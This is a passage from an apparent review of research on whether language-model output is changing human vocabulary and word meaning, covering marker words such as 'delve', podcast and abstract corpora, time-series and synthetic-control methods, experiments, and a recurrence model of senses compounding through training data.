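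If the shift comes from a change in who publishes, it should disappear when researchers look at one region, journal or author at a time. The mix of authors has changed. According to Bekkerman and colleagues, the yearly number of computer science papers from Asia grew by about 1,000 a year before 2023 and by about 4,500 a year afterwards. But in the Korean data, the rising words became more common in about nine out of ten journals with enough abstracts to tell. Liu also followed 9,573 people who had posted on Stack Exchange both before and after ChatGPT's release. Their use of marker words rose more on sites with more programming questions. This difference was about 60% as large as the one for all users, though only one of Liu's two measures was statistically significant. New contributors therefore probably don't explain the whole rise.

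Journals can also change the text they print. After 2022, the content of biomedical papers seemed to become more alike much faster than before. Bekkerman and colleagues traced most of this to standard statements about licensing, data and authors' roles. When they removed 105 related terms, most of the decline in diversity disappeared.

Writing assistants such as Grammarly were popular well before 2022, so their influence should appear as gradual growth that does not speed up at ChatGPT's release. Otherwise, it may look much like a language model's influence. Geng and Trotta, in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, cite research in which Grammarly sometimes had effects similar to ChatGPT's. A direct test would run the same old passages through both kinds of tool and compare the words each one changes. Miletić and Falk recommend such a study but did not conduct one.

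Machine translation could add formal vocabulary to papers by authors who draft in another language. If it caused the change, the change should be strongest in texts that show other signs of translation. Lee found that the typical signs of translated Korean became rarer as the marker words became more common. Marker words also rose in Korean abstracts whose English versions contained none, at 30–66% of the rate found where the English versions did contain them. However, people also translate with language models, so translation is not always a rival explanation. Kousha and Thelwall cite a 2024 survey of 1,711 academics in which translation was the most common use of generative AI in research, at 13.5%.

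### New senses from talk about AI

Some words have gained new senses since 2022 because people needed to talk about language models. A *prompt* is now often the text a user gives a model, and a model *hallucinates* when it states something false as fact. In Miletić and Falk's papers, *prompt* rose from 33 to 303 uses per million words, and its neighborhood became denser, as expected of a word that had become a technical term.

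*Prompt* and *hallucinate* have changed meaning, even for people who never use a model. But their new senses spread because people began talking about a new subject, as happened with *variant* during the pandemic, and would have spread even if nobody had ever published a sentence that a model wrote. Researchers who count these words as evidence that model output is changing human language will therefore overstate its influence, especially since the words are likely to top any list of recent changes.

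Two checks can separate changes that come from people writing about AI from changes that come from model output. The first is to remove every text that discusses AI and measure again. A sense that comes from talk about AI should largely disappear, while a usage that comes from model output should remain in papers on subjects such as soil chemistry. The second is to have a model edit old texts on unrelated subjects. The model is unlikely to add the new sense of *prompt* to a paper about soil, but it may well replace *use* with *utilize*.

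### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series tests whether a trend changed at a particular date. Researchers measure something every month, such as the frequency of a word, and fit a line that can jump and bend at that date. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, a study of preprints published in October, used this equation:

y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂I_t + β₃T_t + ε_t

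Here y_t is the average for month t, β₀ is the starting level and ε_t is the part the line does not explain. I_t is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. T_t is 0 before that date and counts the months since. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the jump in level and β₃ is the change in slope.

Suppose one sense of a word had been gaining 0.1 percentage points a month, jumped by 2 points in November 2022 and then gained 0.3 points a month. β₁ would be 0.1, β₂ would be 2 and β₃ would be 0.2. After 24 months, the sense would be 2 + 24 × 0.2 = 6.8 points above its projected share.

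Distinguishing a jump from a change in slope helps to identify causes, because a new source in the corpus or a new journal template can produce a sudden jump, while a technology that people adopt gradually should mostly change the slope. The regression that Bekkerman and colleagues fitted to word frequencies has no term for a jump, so a jump would appear as a steeper trend in its results. With or without that term, a regression can't rule out another cause that began at the same time, so some researchers add a comparison series, as in a synthetic control.

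Hubarava and Ineichen analyzed the titles and abstracts of 638,937 preprints dated up to April 2026. The arXiv preprints start in 2015 and include 403,247 on artificial intelligence, 115,255 on statistics and 38,424 on quantitative biology. The other 82,011 are from medRxiv, a server for medical research, and start in June 2019. Hubarava and Ineichen measured 76 features, including linking words, punctuation, readability, sentence structure and 30 words and phrases associated with language models.

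To compare features, they divided each yearly change in slope by the feature's monthly standard deviation before November 2022. The table shows some results for abstracts. Tree depth measures how deeply the phrases in a sentence are nested.

| Change in slope | AI | Quantitative biology | Statistics | medRxiv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *across* | 6.10 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 3.10 |
| *align* | 3.14 | 1.51 | 1.92 | 2.71 |
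| Syllables per word | 4.15 | 3.78 | 2.75 | 1.24 |
| Maximum tree depth | −2.13 | −1.31 | −1.69 | −1.88 |
| Hedging words | −1.31 | −0.56 | −0.98 | 0.81 |
| *delve* (not significant) | −5.52 | −2.53 | −2.43 | −3.20 |

The trends shifted toward longer words and less deeply nested sentences in all four fields. In AI abstracts, the Flesch-Kincaid score, which estimates the school grade needed to read a text, rose by an extra 0.54 grades a year, and longer words accounted for 82% of that extra rise.

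The equation fits a straight line, which is a poor fit for a word whose use rises and then falls. For *delve*, the change in slope is therefore negative even though the word became much more common. To address this, Hubarava and Ineichen also projected each earlier trend through 2023 and 2024 and calculated the average difference between the observed values and the projection. In AI abstracts, *delve* was 12.9 standard deviations above its projection. The difference was significant for 174 of the 304 combinations of feature and field.

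The researchers sorted the abstracts in each field into at most ten topics and found similar changes in many of them, including topics unrelated to language models. They did not calculate how much of each overall change came from a shift in the mix of topics. Changes in titles matched those in abstracts less well. In AI, 74% of features changed in the same direction in both, but in quantitative biology only 51% did, about what chance would produce.

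They also refitted the equation with false dates in January of each year from 2018 to 2021, using five features in each field where the data allowed. In 19 of 20 comparisons, November 2022 gave the largest change in slope. This result supports a late break, but less strongly than it seems, because they chose the five features for their large changes at that date.

The false dates also often produced sizable changes, which Hubarava and Ineichen interpret as earlier drift. They do not state whether these fits included the months after ChatGPT's release. If so, some of the apparent drift may be an artifact. For example, if a feature was flat until November 2022 and then rose steadily, a fit that weighted all months equally would show about 70% of the real change in slope at a false date of January 2021. For *across* in AI abstracts, the actual figure was 79%. Liu avoided this problem by running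 the placebo test only on data from before December 2022.

The medRxiv results need particular caution. Only 41 months of data precede ChatGPT's release, and 32 of those fall in March 2020 or later, so the projection mostly extends a pandemic trend.

None of the 76 features measures what a word means. Hubarava and Ineichen used embeddings only to sort abstracts by topic, and they acknowledge that counts of hedging words ignore how authors use them in context. In AI papers, the rise of *align* may come partly from discussion of aligning models with human values, while in medicine it more likely comes from phrases such as "our results align with". Checking this would require sorting the uses by sense.

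The grammatical measures are the most relevant to meaning, mainly because grammatical changes can be mistaken for changes in meaning. In AI abstracts, determiners such as *the* before the object of a preposition fell from 40.6 to 24.5 per 1,000 words. If authors now write "model performance" where they once wrote "the performance of the model", the words around both nouns change while the nouns' meanings stay the same. A general change in sentence structure could move the vectors of many words at once, which is another reason to compare marker words with control words.

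To apply the method to meaning, researchers could make y_t the share of a word's uses that have a given sense. Labeling 30 uses by hand from each quarter between 2015 and 2026 would take about 1,400 judgments per word.

### Dose-response tests

If language models are the cause, words that models favor more strongly should change more. Word frequencies pass simple versions of this test. In Juzek's news archive, the 20 words that the model overused most rose more in frequency than the top 50 did. On Stack Exchange, Liu found that a list of 56 marker words rose 14% above its earlier trend, while the largest rise among 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies was only about 7%.

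For meaning, what matters is how differently the model uses a word, as well as how often. Suppose a sense accounts for a share s_h of people's uses of a word and a share s_m of the model's uses, and that the model supplies a share w of all occurrences. The composition effect alone would then change the sense's share by:

change = w(s_m − s_h)

If a model overuses *delve* but only in its ordinary sense, w is large but s_m equals s_h, so the formula predicts no change in meaning. Researchers could estimate s_h from text written before 2022 and s_m from text they generate with the model, then check whether the predicted and observed changes match across many words. A shift in topics would be unlikely to produce a match in both size and direction. Miletić and Falk's data would allow a small version of this test, though it could not show whether a model had edited the text or writers had adopted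 the model's usage themselves.

Change should also be larger where people use models more, but the Stack Exchange study shows that this is difficult to test. Liu expected the largest rise on programming sites, but the amount of code in a site's questions explained only 3% of the variation between sites. The share of answers edited within 30 days explained 18%. Marker words rose by about 29% relative to matched controls on the third of sites with the least editing, but did not change on the third with the most.

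This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. It was absent in a placebo period before ChatGPT, and it appeared among both newcomers and established authors. When Liu randomly reassigned the editing rates among the sites 2,000 times, none produced as strong a relationship. But Liu screened 15 traits to find this one and had no data on who used a model. People who revise their own answers may use models less, or the least edited sites may be the ones where model answers are most useful. Until someone measures model use on each site, the pattern is evidence that the change is uneven, but it is not a true dose-response test.

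The measure of model use also needs to be independent of the words under study. If researchers estimate use from marker words, they will find that those words rose most where use was highest simply because of how they measured it. Surveys and authors' disclosures avoid this problem, though many authors do not disclose their use.

Fields can rank differently depending on whether growth is measured as a percentage or in percentage points. Kousha and Thelwall report that the share of papers with *underscore* in the title, abstract or keywords grew by 3,300% in mathematics between 2022 and 2024, and by about 1,400% in environmental science. In percentage points, the increase was larger in environmental science (about 3.6) than in mathematics (about 1.2). Bekkerman and colleagues compared uses per million words and found the smallest changes in mathematics and the largest in computer science,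 which they consider consistent with known patterns of model use.

In 2026, the odds that a Korean article had marker words in its Korean abstract were 2.3 times as high if its English abstract had them too. The ratio was already between 1.6 and 1.9 before 2023, presumably because some authors write formally in both languages, so most of this association is older than ChatGPT.

### Editing old texts

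When a model edits texts written before ChatGPT's release, their topics and authors stay the same, so new topics, new authors and the end of the pandemic cannot explain a consistent difference between the original and edited versions. Miletić and Falk compared the words that changed most in the papers they studied with those that changed most when GPT-3.5 edited older passages. Almost all the words that appeared on both lists were general vocabulary, while technical terms such as *embedding* changed mainly in the papers. The papers had therefore changed in both topic and style, and editing by models could explain much of the change in style.

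The comparison can also provide evidence against a model having caused a change. After allowing for other features, Miletić and Falk found that very common words such as *the* and *of* were more typical of papers from after ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5's edits had the opposite effect, so this kind of editing cannot have caused that change.

Results also depend on what people ask the model to do. Lee gave five models various requests and counted how many of the resulting Korean abstracts contained at least one of the 47 surging words. The share was 61–70% when the models drafted an abstract of normal length from a title, 40–48% when they rewrote a rough draft, and 26–35% when they polished a finished abstract. Of the finished abstracts, 24% already contained one of the words before polishing. About 60% of real abstracts from 2026 contained one, so light polishing of this kind could not have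 produced the shift even if every author had used it.

A similar experiment on *utilize* should therefore include several kinds of request. It would show whether a model can produce the observed change in meaning, but researchers would still need evidence on timing and on whether authors actually used models in that way.

### Why *delve* fell while *significant* kept rising

Geng and Trotta tracked words in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. *Delve* and *intricate* began to decline around April 2024, soon after researchers had identified them as signs of ChatGPT. *Significant* and *additionally*, which ChatGPT also favors, kept rising, while *is* and *are*, which it tends to avoid, kept falling.

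Geng and Trotta conclude that authors kept using models but removed the words that had become notorious. They point out that by January 2025, two papers that had highlighted words such as *intricate* had 87 and 58 citations, while their own paper on words such as *significant* had 11. Citations are a poor guide to what most authors had heard about *delve*, however, because the word was discussed far beyond research papers. Geng and Trotta also argue that GPT-4o cannot have started the decline, because the decline began before OpenAI released the model in May 2024. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since authors also used other models and companies update their models between major releases.

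Different prompts could have a similar effect, since an author can tell a model to avoid certain words. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini not to use *realm*, *pivotal*, *intricate* or *showcasing*, it used them less often but did not stop.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Eleven of its 17 marker words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but only six were still at more than twice their earlier level in 2026. The study favors newer models as the explanation for this decline, arguing that if authors had been deliberately avoiding marker words, they would have avoided all of them. But authors can only avoid the words they know about, so an uneven decline fits both newer models and deliberate avoidance.

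Seven of the eleven words fell below their pre-ChatGPT frequency. If newer models had merely stopped overusing them, the words should have returned to roughly that frequency. Either people now avoid them in their own writing too, or newer models use them less than people do.

The Korean data suggest that newer models explain at least part of the decline. Korean marker words typical of 2024 had also become less common by 2026, and a Korean model released in late 2024 still produced the older set when Lee tested it. Authors are unlikely to have learned to avoid particular Korean verbs from publicity about *delve*, though they may have noticed the pattern themselves. The English decline could have started so early because authors avoided the words, and continued because of newer models. To separate these causes, researchers could give models from each year the same old passages to edit. If current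 models still add *intricate* but new papers rarely contain it, authors are removing it or telling the models not to use it.

A fixed list of marker words will increasingly underestimate model use. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that the frequency of marker words in assisted text fell from 3.5 times their background rate in 2023 to 1.5 times by 2026, while the share of assisted papers rose to more than half.

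Updating the list is enough if models have changed. If authors are deleting conspicuous words or banning them in prompts, a new list will work only until it becomes well known. Geng and Trotta therefore recommend tracking common words that few readers associate with chatbots, including words that models use less often than people do.

Deletion would cause the most trouble for studies of meaning, because authors are most likely to remove *delve* where it sounds like a chatbot and keep it where it seems natural. The remaining uses would then resemble those from before 2022, and a study of the word's meaning could miss a change that the model had introduced. Authors have less reason to remove *ensure* or *significant*, so the remaining uses of those words should show more accurately how published text has changed.

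## Testing whether people take up model usage themselves

Because published text may contain a model's words, researchers have looked for people adopting model usage in unscripted speech and in experiments. Recordings of speech show how large numbers of people talk in ordinary life, but researchers don't know how much model text each speaker has read. In an experiment, researchers decide what each person reads, but only briefly and in an artificial task.

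### Finding unscripted speech

For the July 2026 version of their podcast study, Yakura and colleagues started with about 1.4 million English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They took ten minutes from the middle of each episode and kept those where this slice had at least two speakers and four exchanges. Because dialogue can also be scripted, they trained a program to recognize spontaneous speech. Three coders who didn't know the purpose of the study rated clips from 399 episodes, using signs such as filler words, hesitations and self-corrections. The program learned from these ratings and then scored the rest. After both filters, 824,634 episodes remained, with 737,083 hours of audio.

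The researchers transcribed every episode with the same software. They had noticed that *um* suddenly became more common in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its transcription model.

The spontaneity filter is about 90% accurate, which may not be enough. Suppose a tenth of the episodes that pass it were really scripted, and *delve* had been equally common in both kinds before ChatGPT. If the word then became five times as common in the scripted episodes alone, its overall frequency would rise by 40%. A fivefold increase is conceivable, given how steeply the word rose in biomedical abstracts. Repeating the analysis with a stricter cutoff would show how much misclassified episodes affect the result. Even an unscripted guest may be repeating phrases from a session with ChatGPT an hour earlier, which is a weaker effect than lasting adoption.

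### How a synthetic control works

Yakura and colleagues used a weighted mix of other words to estimate how often *delve* would have been used without language models. This method, called synthetic control, is known from a study of California's tobacco control program that compared the state with a weighted mix of other states.

For each month, the researchers calculated the share of episodes that contained a word and took its logarithm. To find comparison words that ChatGPT was unlikely to have affected, they excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the word under study, because if ChatGPT makes people say *delve*, it may also make them say *explore* less. They also excluded words that GPT models add or remove when editing text, keeping the half of the vocabulary with the most neutral scores. From the remaining words, they chose the 100 whose use had been most similar to that of *delve*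 over the six years before ChatGPT's release.

Next, a program gave each comparison word a weight. If y_j,t is the logarithm for comparison word j in month t, the synthetic control is:

ŷ_t = Σⱼ wⱼ y_j,t, where every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

The program chose the weights that brought ŷ closest to the real word's frequency before the release. For *delve*, most of the weight went to *arc* (24%), *dose* (20%), *convey* (16%), *trauma* (12%) and *Mars* (11%).

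Finally, the researchers kept the weights fixed and continued the synthetic series past November 2022. The effect is the gap y_t − ŷ_t between the base-10 logarithms of the word's real and synthetic frequencies. A gap of 0.158 means the word is 10^0.158 ≈ 1.44 times as common as expected.

The estimate is reliable only if the comparison words would have kept moving with *delve*. *Dose* is a worrying choice because people talked so much about vaccine doses during the pandemic. If its frequency halved afterwards, the synthetic control would fall, and *delve* would look roughly 10–15% more common than expected even if its use had not changed. However, the rise remained significant when the researchers weighted all 100 comparison words by how closely each had tracked *delve*.

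To see how large a gap can arise by chance, they gave each of the 100 comparison words a synthetic control of its own. For every word, they divided the average squared gap after the release by the average squared gap before it. The ratio for *delve* was 4.18, higher than for any of the 100 placebo words. If r placebo words have a ratio at least as high as the real word's, then:

p = (r + 1) / (100 + 1)

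With r = 0, p is about 0.010. This is the lowest value the test can produce, so it shows that *delve* ranked first but not by how much.

### How much individual words changed

The table shows how much more or less common *delve* was than its synthetic control, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The first column of results covers months 13–18 after ChatGPT's release.

| Podcast category | Months 13–18 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
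| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample across categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The evidence for a rise is strong in science and technology, borderline in business and education, and absent in sports and the general sample. The science and technology result barely changed without the ten podcasts that used *delve* most, so a few heavy users did not cause the rise.

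The later fall below the expected level is less certain. It is significant only in the general sample, where use of *delve* had not clearly risen beforehand. Listeners who never adopted the word may have started to avoid it once it became known as a chatbot word. Or the synthetic control may have become less accurate three years after the release.

Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure for 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts. For each word, they used data up to May 2024 to estimate how much the trend in the gap changed at ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that GPT models favored most, 28 rose relative to their earlier trend, 13 of them clearly, and eight fell, two of them clearly. The words that clearly rose included *showcase*, *boast*, *meticulous*, *innovative* and *crucial*. *Boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase* stayed above their expected level after *delve* declined.

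On average, the 36 words gained 0.030 on the logarithmic scale per year, or about 11% over 18 months. The researchers also report that the median word peaked at about 50% above its synthetic control, but that figure uses each word's highest point, so it makes the change look larger than the average trend does. By either measure, the changes are far smaller than those in scientific abstracts. *Underscore* declined in podcasts while it surged in research papers, which suggests that most of its rise in print came from models writing or editing the text.

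The change was weaker among words that GPT models favored less, and words the models tend to avoid did not become rarer. When the researchers moved the assumed release date to each of 28 earlier months, the average change for the 36 words was close to zero, compared with 0.033 at the real date in the same test. A general change in how podcasters talk would not easily explain either the timing or the link to model preferences.

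### The picture-guessing experiment

The podcasts can't show whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change someone's vocabulary, because speakers could have picked up these words from one another or from published articles. Yakura and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 496 participants, most of them native English speakers.

Each participant played 12 rounds of a game with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The participant saw six pictures and questioned the chatbot to find out which one it was describing. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as *mug* instead of *cup* or *repair* instead of *fix*. They randomly assigned which version of the chatbot each participant played with. After each round, participants described the correct picture aloud.

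They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles. Next, with no chatbot present, they described three new pictures aloud for an imagined future player. Together, the pictures gave them one chance to use a word from each pair. Finally, they saw nine pictures and chose which of two synonyms they preferred for each.

| Stage | Used or chose the chatbot's word | Used or chose the other word | Difference in percentage points |
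| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During the game | 61% | 17% | 44 |
| New pictures, after the puzzles | 58% | 23% | 36 |
| Choice between the two words | 63% | 37% | 26 |

The differences at the first two stages are calculated from unrounded figures. Yakura and colleagues report the last result as 13 points above chance, but the figure comparable to the other two is 26 points. The effect was therefore smaller when participants had to consider both words, but still large. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed the chatbot's unusual vocabulary.

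Because participants were exposed to words at random, the experiment leaves little doubt that the chatbot's word choices affected theirs. It is much weaker evidence of lasting change. Yakura and colleagues interpret the result as entrenchment in long-term memory, but the delay was only a few minutes, and participants had said many of the words aloud during the game. The new pictures also required the same kind of description, so participants may have treated the chatbot's words as the right labels for this task.

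The synonyms were also easy to adopt, because everyone knew both words and the researchers had chosen pairs with no strong difference in formality. Someone who says *mug* after hearing it in four rounds of a game might still never say *delve* in conversation. The experiment didn't compare the chatbot with a human partner, so it can't show whether machines have any special influence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people matched a partner's vocabulary more closely when they believed the partner was a computer.

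### A second study of podcasts

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied a much smaller collection of speech with a simpler method. They gathered 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology, using equal numbers of episodes of each from before and after 2022. They started with 34 marker words from their earlier research, 20 of which occurred in the podcasts, and compared them with 87 synonyms.

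Fourteen of the 20 marker words became more common and six became rarer. Five of the rises (*surpass*, *boast*, *strategically*, *align* and *significant*) and two of the declines (*realm* and *crucial*) were significant. On average, weighted by the reliability of each count, the marker words rose by about 23% and the synonyms by about 3%. Only the average rise in the marker words was significant.

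The significance test that Anderson and colleagues used accounts for chance in the counts but not for real differences between words, whose changes ranged from a 141% rise to a 41% fall. A simple t-test on their 20 figures, which does account for those differences, gives an average rise of about 25% and a p-value of about 0.02. The rise is still statistically significant, but the evidence for it is weaker.

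The mix of podcasts is a bigger concern. The number of episodes was equal, but episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast became longer, so it supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. If Fridman and his guests always used these marker words more often than other podcasters, the podcast's larger share alone would raise the average. Comparing each podcast only with its own earlier episodes would remove this effect.

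Anderson and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Some marker words were becoming more common before ChatGPT and may have caught on by themselves, as *touch base* and *dude* once did. *Align* may have risen because podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values. Models could also have amplified a trend that people started. Anderson and colleagues say that to settle the matter, researchers would need to follow individual speakers for years and record how much model text they encounter.

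Both studies found that marker words became moderately more common in science and technology podcasts, though the increase was much smaller than in academic writing. They estimate that use of *delve* rose by 47% and 44%, but the 47% increase is not statistically significant because it reflects a rise from only about 30 uses to 50. Use of *boast* and *surpass* rose clearly in both studies.

The two studies differ on *crucial*, which fell by 25% in the smaller study but rose in the larger one. These results may be compatible, because Anderson and colleagues compared raw frequencies, while Yakura and colleagues compared each word with its projected frequency. A word that was already becoming rarer can keep declining and still be more common than projected. The studies also covered different podcasts, and the smaller one included episodes from 2025, when the use of some marker words had already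 begun to decline.

Yakura and colleagues attribute the rise to ChatGPT, while Anderson and colleagues leave the question open. The placebo tests and the link to model preferences support Yakura and colleagues' conclusion for the most favored words as a group. The evidence is weaker for any single word other than *delve*.

### From exposure to lasting change

A word choice has to survive well beyond a single conversation to become a lasting change in a language. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) describes how this might happen, building on the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's theory that speakers meet competing ways of saying something and build their own way of talking by selecting among them. In this theory, a language changes when many speakers make the same selections.

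Han argues that a model adds an earlier influence by changing how often people encounter each variant. Suppose the people around someone use *delve* rather than *explore* 2% of the time. If a quarter of what that person reads and hears then comes from a model that uses *delve* 30% of the time, their exposure to *delve* rises to 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30% = 9%. Han calls the model a "distributional mediator" rather than another speaker because it draws on the language of millions of people, changes the proportions in training, and passes the result to millions of others.

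Exposure to a word doesn't determine whether people adopt it. Han describes three possible outcomes. A word may spread unnoticed and become ordinary, as *showcase* and *boast* may be doing. It may spread until people recognize it as "AI-like" and drop it, as perhaps happened with *delve*. Or it may never catch on because people have firm habits or dislike how it sounds, as may be the case with *underscore* in podcasts.

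The account allows three outcomes and could explain almost any result after the fact, so its value depends on its predictions. The words models favor most should spread most, and the podcast data support this. When a new model favors different words, people's usage should follow after a delay. Words that people recognize as signs of AI should also decline more than equally favored words that nobody has noticed.

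*Delve* doesn't help distinguish between the last two predictions because it became notorious over the same period that models stopped favoring it. When editing arXiv abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the odds that *delve* would appear by a factor of about 380 and GPT-4o by a factor of about 40, while GPT-5 lowered them slightly. A better test would compare words that models stopped favoring without public notice with words that became notorious but that models still overuse.

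The same reasoning could apply to meaning if the competing variants are senses of one word instead of different words. People would then be less likely to push back, because a shift in *notably* from mostly meaning "especially" to mostly meaning "very" is much harder to notice than a sudden rise in *delve*. If Han is right about the role of recognition, shifts in meaning might last longer than fashions in vocabulary, though no one has tested this.

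### Choosing a word and changing its meaning

The speech studies and the picture game test which words people choose, not what they mean by them. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a theoretical paper on how model output might reshape shared meanings, describes the same gap. It considers the evidence for changes in word frequency substantial, but lists the evidence for changes in concepts and definitions as "None yet; hypothesis".

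Yakura and colleagues sorted word uses by sense, but only to clean their counts. For *swift*, for example, a language model removed references to Taylor Swift and the SWIFT banking network. They fixed the list of acceptable senses in advance and counted all of them together, so a shift from one listed sense to another would leave the total unchanged. The cleaning could also remove uses of the word in a new sense.

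The picture game also holds meaning as constant as possible, because both words in a pair describe the same picture. But a participant who starts calling a cracked vase *fractured* may have switched to a synonym, or may now think that *fractured* covers more kinds of damage. To find out, researchers could show participants pictures of increasingly damaged objects and ask which ones *fractured* fits.

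No published experiment appears to have exposed people to a model's shifted use of a word and tested weeks later what they took the word to mean. The closest is probably *What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025), in which 36 people discussed a "good activity" and a "memorable party" with a chatbot. In the first of two studies, 15 of 20 participants accepted the chatbot's suggestion that a good activity was a thrilling one. When it then said that the friend they were planning for loved baking, 12 of the 15 switched to a baking class. But they had learned something about the friend, and *good* could have meant the same thing to them throughout. The paper also describes no control group or delayed test.

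Psychologists have shown that recent experience can change how people understand a word, which makes such an experiment worthwhile. *Pen*, for example, usually means a writing instrument but can also mean an enclosure for animals. According to *Retuning of Lexical-Semantic Representations*, meeting a word once in its less common sense makes people more likely to interpret it that way 20–30 minutes later. Gilbert, Davis and colleagues (2018), in *Listeners and Readers Generalize Their Experience With Word Meanings Across Modalities*, found that the effect carries over between reading and listening. Reading a chatbot's replies could therefore influence how someone understands speech.

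People can also learn entirely new senses without trying. In *Learning new word meanings from story reading*, participants read stories that used familiar words with invented meanings. Immediately afterwards, they recalled 62.1% of the meanings, compared with 85.2% after deliberate study. The invented senses in this line of research are easy to notice. In *The Role of Sleep in Learning New Meanings for Familiar Words*, for example, *foam* meant a safe hidden in a piece of furniture. A model's looser use of *utilize* would be much harder to notice, and perhaps harder to learn.

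### An experiment on meaning

Researchers could start with about a dozen words that each have two established senses, such as *notably* ("especially" or "very") and *crucial* ("decisive" or "important"). Each participant would see half the words, chosen at random, mainly in one sense and the rest mainly in the other. Everyone would see every word equally often, so a difference in interpretation could not come from frequency alone.

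For two weeks, participants would use a chatbot for ordinary tasks such as planning a trip or summarizing an article. Its replies would include each word about 30 times, always in the assigned sense and never with a definition. Researchers would check the replies before participants saw them, because a model may not always use the words as instructed. Some participants could receive the same replies from what they believe is a person, to test whether the source matters.

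The main test would come four weeks after the last session, with no model available. It would measure interpretation by having participants read sentences that allow both senses and answer questions about them. For example, "The method was notably accurate on short texts" may mean that it was very accurate, or that it was more accurate on short texts than on long ones. Asking whether the writer was comparing short texts with long ones would show which sense a participant understood without drawing attention to the word. The instructions should attribute the sentences to human writers, since people might learn what a chatbot means by *notably* without changing how they interpret the word when a person uses it.

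To measure unaided use, researchers would ask participants to record short spoken explanations and to finish sentences that already contain the words. The spoken explanations are more natural, but many people would never say *notably*, so the sentence completions are also necessary. Readers who don't know which sense each participant encountered would then label the sense of every use.

A separate group should take the test 20 minutes after its last session. If an effect appeared then but vanished within four weeks, it would be ordinary priming. These participants shouldn't also provide the main four-week results, because an early test can help people remember a new meaning. Testing people weeks later is practical. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot that deliberately argued for stricter or more lenient judgments influenced 53 participants,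 and the effect was larger two weeks later. Incidental exposure to a word sense would probably have a much smaller effect.

The experiment should therefore be able to detect a small difference. Suppose people favor a given sense in 55% of answers after exposure to that sense and in 50% after exposure to the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 1,560 answers from each condition. If each person gave one answer for each of 12 words, about 260 people would have to complete the four-week test. Researchers would need to start with about 370 if 30% dropped out, plus the people for the 20-minute test.

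If both interpretation and unaided use shifted, the experiment would show that model text can change what people mean by a word, but not that it is doing so, because few people encounter *notably* 30 times in two weeks in only one sense. Recordings of speech could help determine whether the change is happening if researchers sorted the uses of each word by sense and compared the periods before and after 2022. The smaller podcast collection has too few examples, with only about 30 uses of *delve* from the earlier period, but the 737,083 hours that Yakura and colleagues transcribed should contain thousands.

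## Consequences for training data and evaluation

A model's way of using a word can reach later models even if no reader adopts it. People publish text that a model wrote or edited, developers collect that text from the web, and a later model learns from it. If each model favors the same sense of a word, that sense could become more common with each generation of models.

### A recurrence for a favored sense

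Let sₜ be the favored sense's share of a word's uses in the text published in round t. Let h be its share in people's unaided writing, which for now stays constant. The next model learns from the published text, but suppose its training also multiplies the odds of the favored sense by a factor k. The sense's share in the model's own text is then:

mₜ = k sₜ / (1 − sₜ + k sₜ)

If models supply a share w of the word's occurrences in the next round, the published share becomes:

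sₜ₊₁ = (1 − w)h + w mₜ

If a model writes a quarter of all text and uses a word three times as often as people do, it produces half of that word's occurrences.

In that case, with w = 0.5, h = 20% and k = 3, the favored sense starts at 20% of uses, or odds of 1 to 4. The model triples the odds to 3 to 4, or 43% of uses. Mixing equal amounts of human and model uses gives 31%. The next three rounds give 39%, 43% and 45%, and the share settles at about 46%. It stops rising there because people keep supplying uses with the old balance of senses.

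The table shows where the share settles for other values, always starting from 20%.

| Models' share of the word's uses | Sense disfavored (k = 1/3) | No preference (k = 1) | Mild preference (k = 1.5) | Strong preference (k = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 17% | 20% | 23% | 29% |
| 50% | 12% | 20% | 29% | 46% |
| 75% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 71% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Without human text, even a mild preference eventually eliminates the other senses, but human text limits this effect. The shift fades if later models lose the preference. When w is 0.5 and k falls to 1, the excess over 20% halves each round, so the share drops from 46% to 33% and then 26%.

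Developers can also keep old text in the training data, which limits how far the preference compounds but does not remove it. If half of every training set came from before 2022, the share would settle at 37% instead of 46%. But a model trained only on old text would still raise the published share to 31%, because the preference comes from the training process rather than the text. Juzek and Ward's comparison of Llama models suggests that this is realistic for word choice, since most of the overuse arose after the initial training.

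The result changes if people adopt what they read. If unaided usage moves a tenth of the way toward published usage in each round, the favored sense accounts for 38% of unaided uses and 57% of published uses after ten rounds. Both shares keep rising toward 100%, however slowly, because human text no longer holds usage near a fixed point. In the long run, whether people adopt model usage therefore matters more than the exact share of model text. These numbers are only illustrative, because no study covered here has estimated k or the rate of adoption for any word sense.

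### Model collapse and the replies

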